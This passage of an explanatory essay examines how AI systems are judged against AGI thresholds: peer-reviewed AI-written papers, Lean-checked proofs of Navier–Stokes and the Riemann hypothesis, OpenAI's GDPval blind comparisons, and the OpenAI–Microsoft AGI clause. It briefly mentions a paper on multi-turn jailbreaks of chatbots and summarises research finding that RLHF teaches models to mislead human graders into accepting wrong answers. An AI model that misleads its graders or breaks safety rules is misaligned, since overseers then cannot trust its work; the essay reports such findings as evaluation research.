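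In 2026 the most prominent claims moved from competitions to research problems, which have no coordinators or marking scheme. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote in November that many of these results had yet to go through the standard computer checks. Until somebody runs those checks or referees read the proofs, those results remain the company's own claims.

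### Papers that passed peer review

Goertzel's 2014 survey lists another possible test, in which an AI system chooses a research problem, reads the literature, does the research and publishes it. Journal and conference referees would grade the work. This sounds more demanding than earning a degree, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for an experiment, analyses the results and writes the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, with the workshop organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

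One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed. The paper reported that a method for improving neural networks hadn't worked. No human edited the text, but people chose the broad topic to fit the workshop and picked the three submissions from a larger set the system had produced. Sakana's own researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

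The acceptance threshold was also low. Sakana says workshops like this one accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 65% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in about 96% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore weak evidence that the system works as well as the average researcher who submits to the workshop.

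Intology, another start-up, had a stronger result. Its system Zochi produced a paper that passed review for the main conference of ACL 2025, the leading meeting in computational linguistics. The conference accepted about a fifth of submissions. The paper, *Tempest*, describes a way to make chatbots break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. The senior reviewer gave it 4 out of 5, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. The company says people mainly contributed figures and formatting.

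Intology had already placed Zochi's papers in ICLR workshops without telling the organisers that they were AI-generated. Some academics complained that the company had used reviewers as unpaid graders without their consent. Their complaint is fair, although reviewers do mark more naturally when they don't expect AI papers. The larger problem in judging whether Zochi is a general researcher is that we can't tell from a single accepted paper how many ideas, runs or drafts the company discarded first.

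### How often two committees disagree

Acceptance also depends heavily on which reviewers a paper gets. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has measured this twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee rejected more than three-quarters of the papers, so most of their agreement was on rejections. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

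*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment. In 2021, two committees considered 882 papers and disagreed about 23% of them. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for acceptance. If two committees each accept about 23% of papers and disagree on about 23%, a paper that one accepts has about a 50% chance of acceptance by the other, and a paper that one rejects has about a 15% chance. Acceptance is therefore about 3.3 times as likely for a paper that a second committee would accept as for one it would reject. That ratio is far too small to support a claim about AGI, even if we set aside what writing a good paper shows about other abilities. Cortes and Lawrence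 reanalysed the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and concluded that reviewers are good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. They found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and the papers' later citation counts.

The same noise makes a rejection hard to interpret, so a start-up could keep submitting the same paper until a conference accepts it. A paper with a 15% chance of acceptance at each of three conferences would get into at least one about 39% of the time.

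Graders who know the research question well may do better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished pieces of NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

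An author who has spent months on a question knows which experiments are decisive and which results look impressive but don't answer it. A conference referee has a few hours with an unfamiliar paper and usually can't rerun the code. But authors may be harsh towards an answer that differs from their own, and two cases can't establish a failure rate. Unlike Sakana's and Intology's results, the study at least avoids one form of selection, because the company that built the system didn't pick which papers the graders would see.

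### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof leaves less room for differences of taste than a machine-learning paper, and a computer can now check it. Mathematicians use Lean for this, a programming language precise enough for a program to verify every step of an argument. The two most famous AI results of 2026 relied on Lean.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can break down so that some quantity grows without limit. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution written out in full in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The company had reportedly spent $15 million and used 10,000 AI agents.

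ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many people find OpenAI's result credible, although it has no formal recognition yet. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI used the same route he and his collaborator Levent Alpöge had been following. Others accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but the company denies wrongdoing.

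Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen raised a different problem in October. According to Torres's summary of their paper, the Lean proof that accompanied OpenAI's announcement doesn't correspond to the written proof. If they are right, a referee who read the written proof and a computer that checked the Lean code would have assessed different arguments, so the written proof could contain a mistake even if the code were correct.

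On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

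Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 pages.

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had set out four questions that people should ask about any proof an AI system writes in Lean. Over the following day, volunteers and the organisations behind Lean answered them for this one:

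1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording.
2. **Does the code compile?** Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled it independently, followed by others.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's, which rules out a changed definition that makes the theorem trivial.
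4. **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. Jennifer Nielsen, a physics student, has insisted since the first day that the proof has a fatal flaw, but Singal (2026) writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that, as far as experts are concerned, everything has held up. By this field's standards of evidence, the classical result is about as secure as a new result can be.

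However, programs checked correctness, so this wasn't a peer-graded threshold in the usual sense. The Clay Institute's prize comes closer, because its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

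Human judges also want more than correctness. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't explain why, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands it.

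A rival proof illustrates how hard it is for people to grade work on this scale. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading it for months and called it credible, without major gaps. Within about eight hours, several readers using AI models had reported problems. These problems suggest that even an expert can miss things in a proof of about a thousand pages after months of reading, and that nobody could referee one of 60,000 pages. They don't show that Masullo's approach fails, since he said the draft wasn't fit for submission.

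### How much of the Riemann proof was Claude's

Alpöge was a trained researcher with a long-standing interest in the problem. He has a doctorate from Princeton and a prize for young researchers, and after finishing his degree at Harvard he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve it. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* says he worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, although Quanta describes months of repeated, expert-guided work.

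By his own account, he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there Claude made a series of technical advances, some of them beyond his command of the mathematics, and it "far outpaced me near the finish line", as thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz thinks Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

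An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do without this guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of the model had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Anthropic said then that it didn't expect those methods to lead to a full proof. The difference between August and November could be due to a better model, Alpöge's ideas, or both. Outsiders can't tell which, because Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and nobody has published a record of the whole collaboration.

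His description may be generous to his employer's product. Anthropic had gone public the day before he announced the proof. This doesn't affect the Lean checks, which anyone can repeat, but his word is almost the only evidence for the division of credit. A grader would need to know that division under a definition that requires autonomy.

### What one verified proof says about generality

Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI, responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived and welcoming the world to the "singularity", a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. Superintelligence normally means ability well beyond the human level, so he was claiming more than AGI. El Cronista (2026) points out that he didn't name the model he meant or offer specific evidence.

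Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't do what an eight-year-old can do without training. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he wrote in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduces. Other users answered that driverless taxis already carry passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

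Most current definitions of AGI leave out physical skills, so failing at driving or household chores doesn't count against a system under them. But LeCun's point about practice matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A 17-year-old has lived about 150,000 hours, including sleep. LeCun says developers have billions of hours of driving data, which is thousands of times as much. A full comparison would also have to include whatever evolution built into the teenager, and nobody knows how to measure that in hours.

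LeCun's comparison is also weak because the software that drives a car isn't the model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The driving software's failures show what the whole industry can't yet do. To find out whether Claude is general, someone would have to test Claude itself on a wide range of tasks.

Defenders of Chen and colleagues' view can now claim the proof as a result in the third tier, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, although a human collaborated on it. The proof counts for little on the psychometric scale, because surplus ability in mathematics earns no extra points.

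The proof's value as evidence depends mainly on how likely it is that a system without general ability could have helped to produce it. Deep Blue showed that people had badly underestimated the equivalent likelihood for chess. The Riemann hypothesis seems a better test, since a proof draws on large parts of number theory and most mathematicians expected it to need new ideas. It is also harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unproven until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

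Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to anything that people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI considers this possible, but also describes a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. These predictions are compatible. Lean immediately checks whether a step in a proof is valid, so a system can try millions of steps and keep the ones that work, and developers can use the same signal in training. There is no such check for a wedding plan, because its success depends on the couple, the guests and the weather, and the best available graders are professional wedding planners.

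## Professionals comparing AI and human work blind

A wedding planner could grade an AI system's plan by comparing it with another planner's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI's GDPval, the fullest test so far in which working professionals grade AI work, applies this method to 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes it as a test of "economically valuable tasks". OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in almost the same words, so people can easily mistake a high score for a finding about AGI.

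### How OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks

The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, finance, health care and government. Within each sector they took up to five occupations with the highest total wages, as long as the work was mostly digital. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. They used GPT-4o to classify every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives, and workers in all 44 earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

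Members of each occupation then wrote 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. They needed at least four years of experience in the job and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. For each task, the writer supplied a brief, any files it referred to, and a finished piece of work. Other professionals reviewed each task several times to check that it resembled real work and that a colleague could complete it from the brief.

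The results published in 2025 come from a subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation, so concierges count as much as software developers, regardless of each occupation's share of the economy. At least half of these tasks would take an experienced professional five hours or more.

### One task from brief to verdict

One of the tasks for audio and video technicians concerns a touring band. The full brief appears in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, published by a company that tests AI models. The technician has to draw a stage plot, a one-page plan that tells each venue where to put the band's equipment. Grading works as follows:

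1. **The brief** lists what each of the five musicians needs. The drummer, for example, wants a floor loudspeaker at the ten o'clock position, and the bass player also plays an accordion that has to be connected. The plot must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.
2. **Two plots** answer the brief. The technician who wrote the task makes one, and the AI system makes the other.
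3. **A grader**, who is also an audio and video technician, receives the brief and both plots without labels. She might check that the bass player is at stage right. That means the performers' right as they face the audience, so it is on the left of this page.
4. **Her verdict** is that the AI's plot is better than the technician's, as good, or worse, and she explains why.

In the 2025 study, each system attempted each task three times, and three graders judged every attempt. Suppose the nine verdicts on the band's plot were three "better", one "as good" and five "worse" (these numbers are invented). The system would win or tie in four of nine comparisons, or 44%. Its overall score is the average over all tasks.

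The graders spent more than an hour on a typical comparison. They could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders' opinions of AI could therefore have affected their verdicts.

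### From under half to 85%

The best system in September 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. By April 2026 several systems were far above 50%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

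| System | Results published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

OpenAI produced the April figures itself, including those for its competitors' models. In the announcement, it didn't say whether professionals or its automated grader had judged the work. This matters because the automated grader, which is built on GPT-5, agreed less with professionals when judging the output of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own responses.

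OpenAI doesn't always report GDPval scores in its announcements. The results tables in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, include several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

When ties count toward a system's score, 50% is below parity with a professional. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 55%. A system that scored 50% with the same share of ties would win 40% of its comparisons and lose 50%. This hardly affects GPT-5.5, which lost only about 15%, but it does affect any threshold set at 50%.

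The comparison also uses only one professional's work per task. That professional is probably better than average, given how OpenAI selected the writers, and she knows exactly what her own brief means, so beating her is a real achievement. But it doesn't place the system at a percentile of skilled adults, as "Levels of AGI" requires, because nobody collected work on the same task from a representative group.

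A win also doesn't mean that an employer could have used the work unchecked. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task herself when she isn't satisfied:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the time the model takes, $R$ is the time the expert needs to review its work, $w$ is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats a professional's, and $H$ is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, $R$ was 109 minutes, $w$ was 39% and $H$ was 404 minutes. That gives about 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times as fast as an expert saves her only about a tenth of her time. With GPT-4o, she would have taken longer than she would alone.

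If the expert accepted 84.9% of the work and the other times stayed the same, the average would fall to about 175 minutes, and review would take up more than 60% of that time. A win rate doesn't show whether anyone could safely skip that review, so it doesn't establish whether the AI has the autonomy that the Charter requires.

### How often graders agree with each other

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how closely graders agreed on whether the AI's work or the professional's was better. They scored two graders' agreement as 100% if both gave the same verdict, 50% if only one declared a tie, and zero if they picked opposite winners. The average was 71%. Graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would average 50%.

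Disagreement among graders limits how high or low a score can go. If there are no ties and every comparison is equally hard to call, agreement of 71% means that each grader sides with the majority about 82% of the time, since $0.824^2 + 0.176^2 \approx 0.71$. A system would then score about 82% if most graders preferred its work on every task, and about 18% if most preferred the human's work on every task.

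Graders agree more when one piece of work is obviously better, which is why GPT-4o could score below 18% and GPT-5.5 above 82%. But disagreement still pulls scores towards 50%. This matters little if the threshold is near 50%, but a threshold of 95% might be out of reach even for a system that was better at everything. Organisers who wanted a threshold that high could have several graders judge each pair and count only the majority verdict.

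OpenAI's automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, five points less than the professionals agreed with each other. However, the professionals' own agreement is a low standard. An automated grader's mistakes are also more likely to follow a pattern, such as favouring a particular style, and repeated grading doesn't average these out.

### What the tasks leave out

The brief for the stage plot includes almost everything the technician needs. On a real tour, she might have to ask the musicians what each wants to hear, then revise the plot if one changes their mind. In GDPval, a system gets one attempt and can't ask questions or get feedback. Professionals rated 89% of the prompts as well specified by the standards of real work.

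To test how much the instructions matter, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled especially to work out the context. Good marks on clear briefs may therefore overstate how well a system would handle a manager's vague request.

GDPval includes only tasks that can be done on a computer, which matters little under most definitions of AGI. But it also excludes much cognitive work, including tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software, confidential personal information or communication between people. Social workers are among the 44 occupations, for example, but the test doesn't include talking to a family. Each task starts from scratch, so a system that can't store long-term memories, like GPT-5, isn't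 penalized for this.

Even within these limits, win rates varied widely by occupation and task length. In some occupations every system had a low win rate in 2025, while the best systems nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. Systems did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Wins and ties also ignore how bad a loss is. Other experts rated the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional:

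- Roughly half the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work.
- About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic cases, about 3%, would have done harm in real use, for example through a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.
- In 23% the new expert disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better.

If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, then nearly 2% of all its work was catastrophic. A pharmacist who made catastrophic errors at that rate wouldn't keep her job, even if most customers preferred her advice to a colleague's. The experts didn't rate the professionals' losing work this way, so there is no human figure for comparison.

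Test designers can penalise such errors more heavily. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Work that contains even one material fabrication scores zero, however good the rest is, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. AI judges look for the fabrications, but human graders could apply the same rule.

### Presentation and substance

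In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as correct calculations. Claude scored higher overall and did best on every file format except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Some of this may come from the tasks, because slides and text are produced by different occupations. The two models also had different tools, since the researchers ran Claude through its ordinary app to use its new file-creation feature.

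A second experiment better isolates the effect of appearance. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote long instructions telling the model to convert its files to images, look at them and fix any faults. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions contained nothing about law, nursing or finance, but they also told the model to check its work against the brief, so some of the gain may have come from better content.

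Professionals sometimes have good reason to reward presentation when they grade, because they know a client can't use a report full of black squares. But presentation can mislead them when polish is easier to see than errors. A neatly drawn stage plot with the bass player on the wrong side looks better than a rough but correct one, and the error may only become obvious when a crew sets up the stage. A GDPval grader spends under two hours on work that would take nearly seven to do, so she has to accept some of it without checking.

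Training can make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This reinforces anything that wins approval, whether a correct calculation or a confident tone. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The training made models better at convincing human graders but no better at the tasks, and the graders accepted wrong answers more often. The graders had only a few minutes per answer, and the models were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may not carry over to GDPval. The same mechanism could still apply, because errors are easier to miss in work that takes longer to check.

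Developers have trained towards GDPval as well. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 that the company trained to see whether its score would improve. The score rose, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement was in accuracy and how much in appearance. Chollet's objection to treating skill gained through training as evidence of general ability therefore applies to GDPval scores.

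There is also evidence that comparisons track substance. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) ranked models by accuracy and by pairwise comparison on tests with known correct answers. The two rankings agreed strongly, despite the worry that comparisons reward superficial style. Harvey's own studies found that when human experts chose between two otherwise comprehensive pieces of legal work, fabrications were one of the main factors in their choice.

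These findings make it unlikely that GDPval scores mostly reflect how the work looks. But if polish gave all AI systems the same advantage over professionals, the ranking of the models would still be right, while their win rates against professionals, which a threshold depends on, would be too high.

### A variant with AI judges

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, on OpenAI's 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo, a rating system from chess, uses the difference between two ratings to predict how often one side beats the other. On the usual scale, a 45-point difference means that judges would prefer the older model's work in about 56% of comparisons.

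AI models, not professionals, judged these comparisons. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026 the company released version 2, on which Astra's score fell, with a panel of three AI judges. The judges for the later version 2.1 are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of them, picked at random, decides which of two anonymous pieces of work is better, so a model may end up judging its own work. GDPval-AA uses the same tasks as GDPval, but because AI models do the grading, it is not a peer-graded threshold in the sense used here.

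According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, most comparisons in version 2 were between two AI systems, and the company set the scale so that human experts' work was worth about 1,000 points. A score above 1,000 would then mean that the judges generally preferred the model's work to the experts'. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, objected both to the AI judges and to the unclear origin of the human rating. The second objection matters for any claim about human level because a 100-point error in the human rating would make every comparison between a model and people wrong by 100 points, though the order of the models would stay the same.

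Astra's lower score is surprising because it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the company's other tests. The 45-point gap is probably not all due to chance, since the leading models' margins of error on version 2.1 are around 20 to 25 points each, which would not usually produce a gap that large. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took only 24 turns per task (a turn is one message together with any tool use), while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and two of Anthropic's models took 60. Astra may have put less work into each document. If so, its score was lower because of its default level of effort, and an observer who took the score as a measure of ability would have concluded that OpenAI's newer model was less capable.

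AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, suggests a second explanation. It sets tasks from business projects that last several weeks, and separately grades whether the work meets a list of requirements, how rigorous its analysis is, and how professionally it is presented. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first two and lower on the third. AI models did this grading too, so the result doesn't show which work professionals would have preferred. But it does show that one model can be better than another at analysis and worse at presentation. GDPval's headline score can't reveal such differences because it records only a single verdict of "better" or "worse".

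### The case for blind comparison

People who defend GDPval can accept these limits and still prefer it to the alternatives. An exam question has one correct answer and usually comes with everything needed to find it. A GDPval task may come with dozens of files and ask for a spreadsheet, an engineering drawing or a video, and a professional who does that job judges the result. The test also has no fixed upper limit, because the organisers can replace the human work with something better once systems regularly beat it.

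Defenders can also argue that graders have the same weaknesses as real customers. A manager who receives a report has limited time, can't redo the analysis, and is impressed by a clear layout. If employers pay for work they judge this way, a test of economic value should include that judgement. This is a good argument if AGI is defined by paid work, at least until hidden errors start to cost the employer money. It is much weaker under the psychometric definition, in which presentation can't substitute for memory or reasoning.

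OpenAI does not present GDPval as a test of AGI either. In the announcement, it mentions AGI only as the company's mission and as something it wants to make more useful to people at work. It calls the test "an early step" and says that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their 44 occupations as a limited first selection of knowledge work. In an interview with TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, concluded only that people in these jobs could hand some of their work to a model and spend the time on something more valuable.

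The objections above therefore apply mainly to people who would use GDPval as a threshold for AGI. In 2025 OpenAI planned later versions with more occupations, more interaction and less clearly defined tasks. Passing those versions would come closer to meeting the Charter's definition.

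## Panels and surveys that vote on AGI itself

Someone still has to decide whether an AI system's marks for exams, proofs or professional work, however high, amount to AGI. In a panel or survey, experts vote on whether the system is AGI instead of marking a piece of its work, and they can consider any evidence they like. OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to settle the question this way, when a great deal of money depended on the answer.

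### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that this limit meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for a contract.

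In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more exact test, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This test measures profitability, which is a poor guide to generality. A narrow system that designed many successful drugs might pass, while a system with all the abilities of a well-educated adult might fail because competitors sold the same thing cheaply. The test made commercial sense, though, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could repay the early investors in full.

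In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that brought in graders. OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. A positive verdict would have had two main consequences:

- The agreement under which OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft would end.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030.

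Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 in either case, including models built after AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict only a little, because as a shareholder Microsoft would have recovered at most about 27 cents of each dollar of revenue share it lost. The panel could only verify a declaration by OpenAI, so it could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it.

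OpenAI didn't name the panel's members in the announcement, or explain who would choose them, how many there would be, or what they would count as AGI. Neither company appears to have published any of this since. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Outsiders didn't know whether that definition was still the $100 billion test. If it was, the experts would have been estimating profits, and the public would have learned very little from their verdict about what the system could do.

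Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Verge both inferred from this wording alone that the clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported their reading in September. When reporters asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a New Stack article quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The panel seems never to have had a declaration to verify.

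### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the one that marked the arrival of AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a Washington Post account in which he told reporters that Astra does qualify. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

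Brockman elaborated in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, and that notes in a scratchpad might work just as well as changes to the model itself. Someone who accepts this could give a system with good notes some credit for long-term memory storage, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

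卜's Chinese account of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, adds that Brockman expected Astra, its predecessor or its successor to cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is in effect a forecast of how people would vote, with each person choosing their own threshold.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) stresses that the briefing came 129 days after the amended deal. By then a declaration no longer affected OpenAI's payments, so the timing doesn't suggest that the company was trying to escape them. The timing also meant that Brockman could make the claim without triggering a required check.

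Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. It was his second announcement of AGI that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and Huang had answered, "I think it's now." Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, notes that Huang qualified this answer. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't asked for the company to last forever, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

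Jensen Huang has declared that AGI has arrived, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which companies train models like Astra. TechSpot points out this conflict of interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang may still be right, but a chip seller has a reason to announce AGI whether or not it exists, so his claim has a likelihood ratio not far above 1 and should hardly change anyone's belief.

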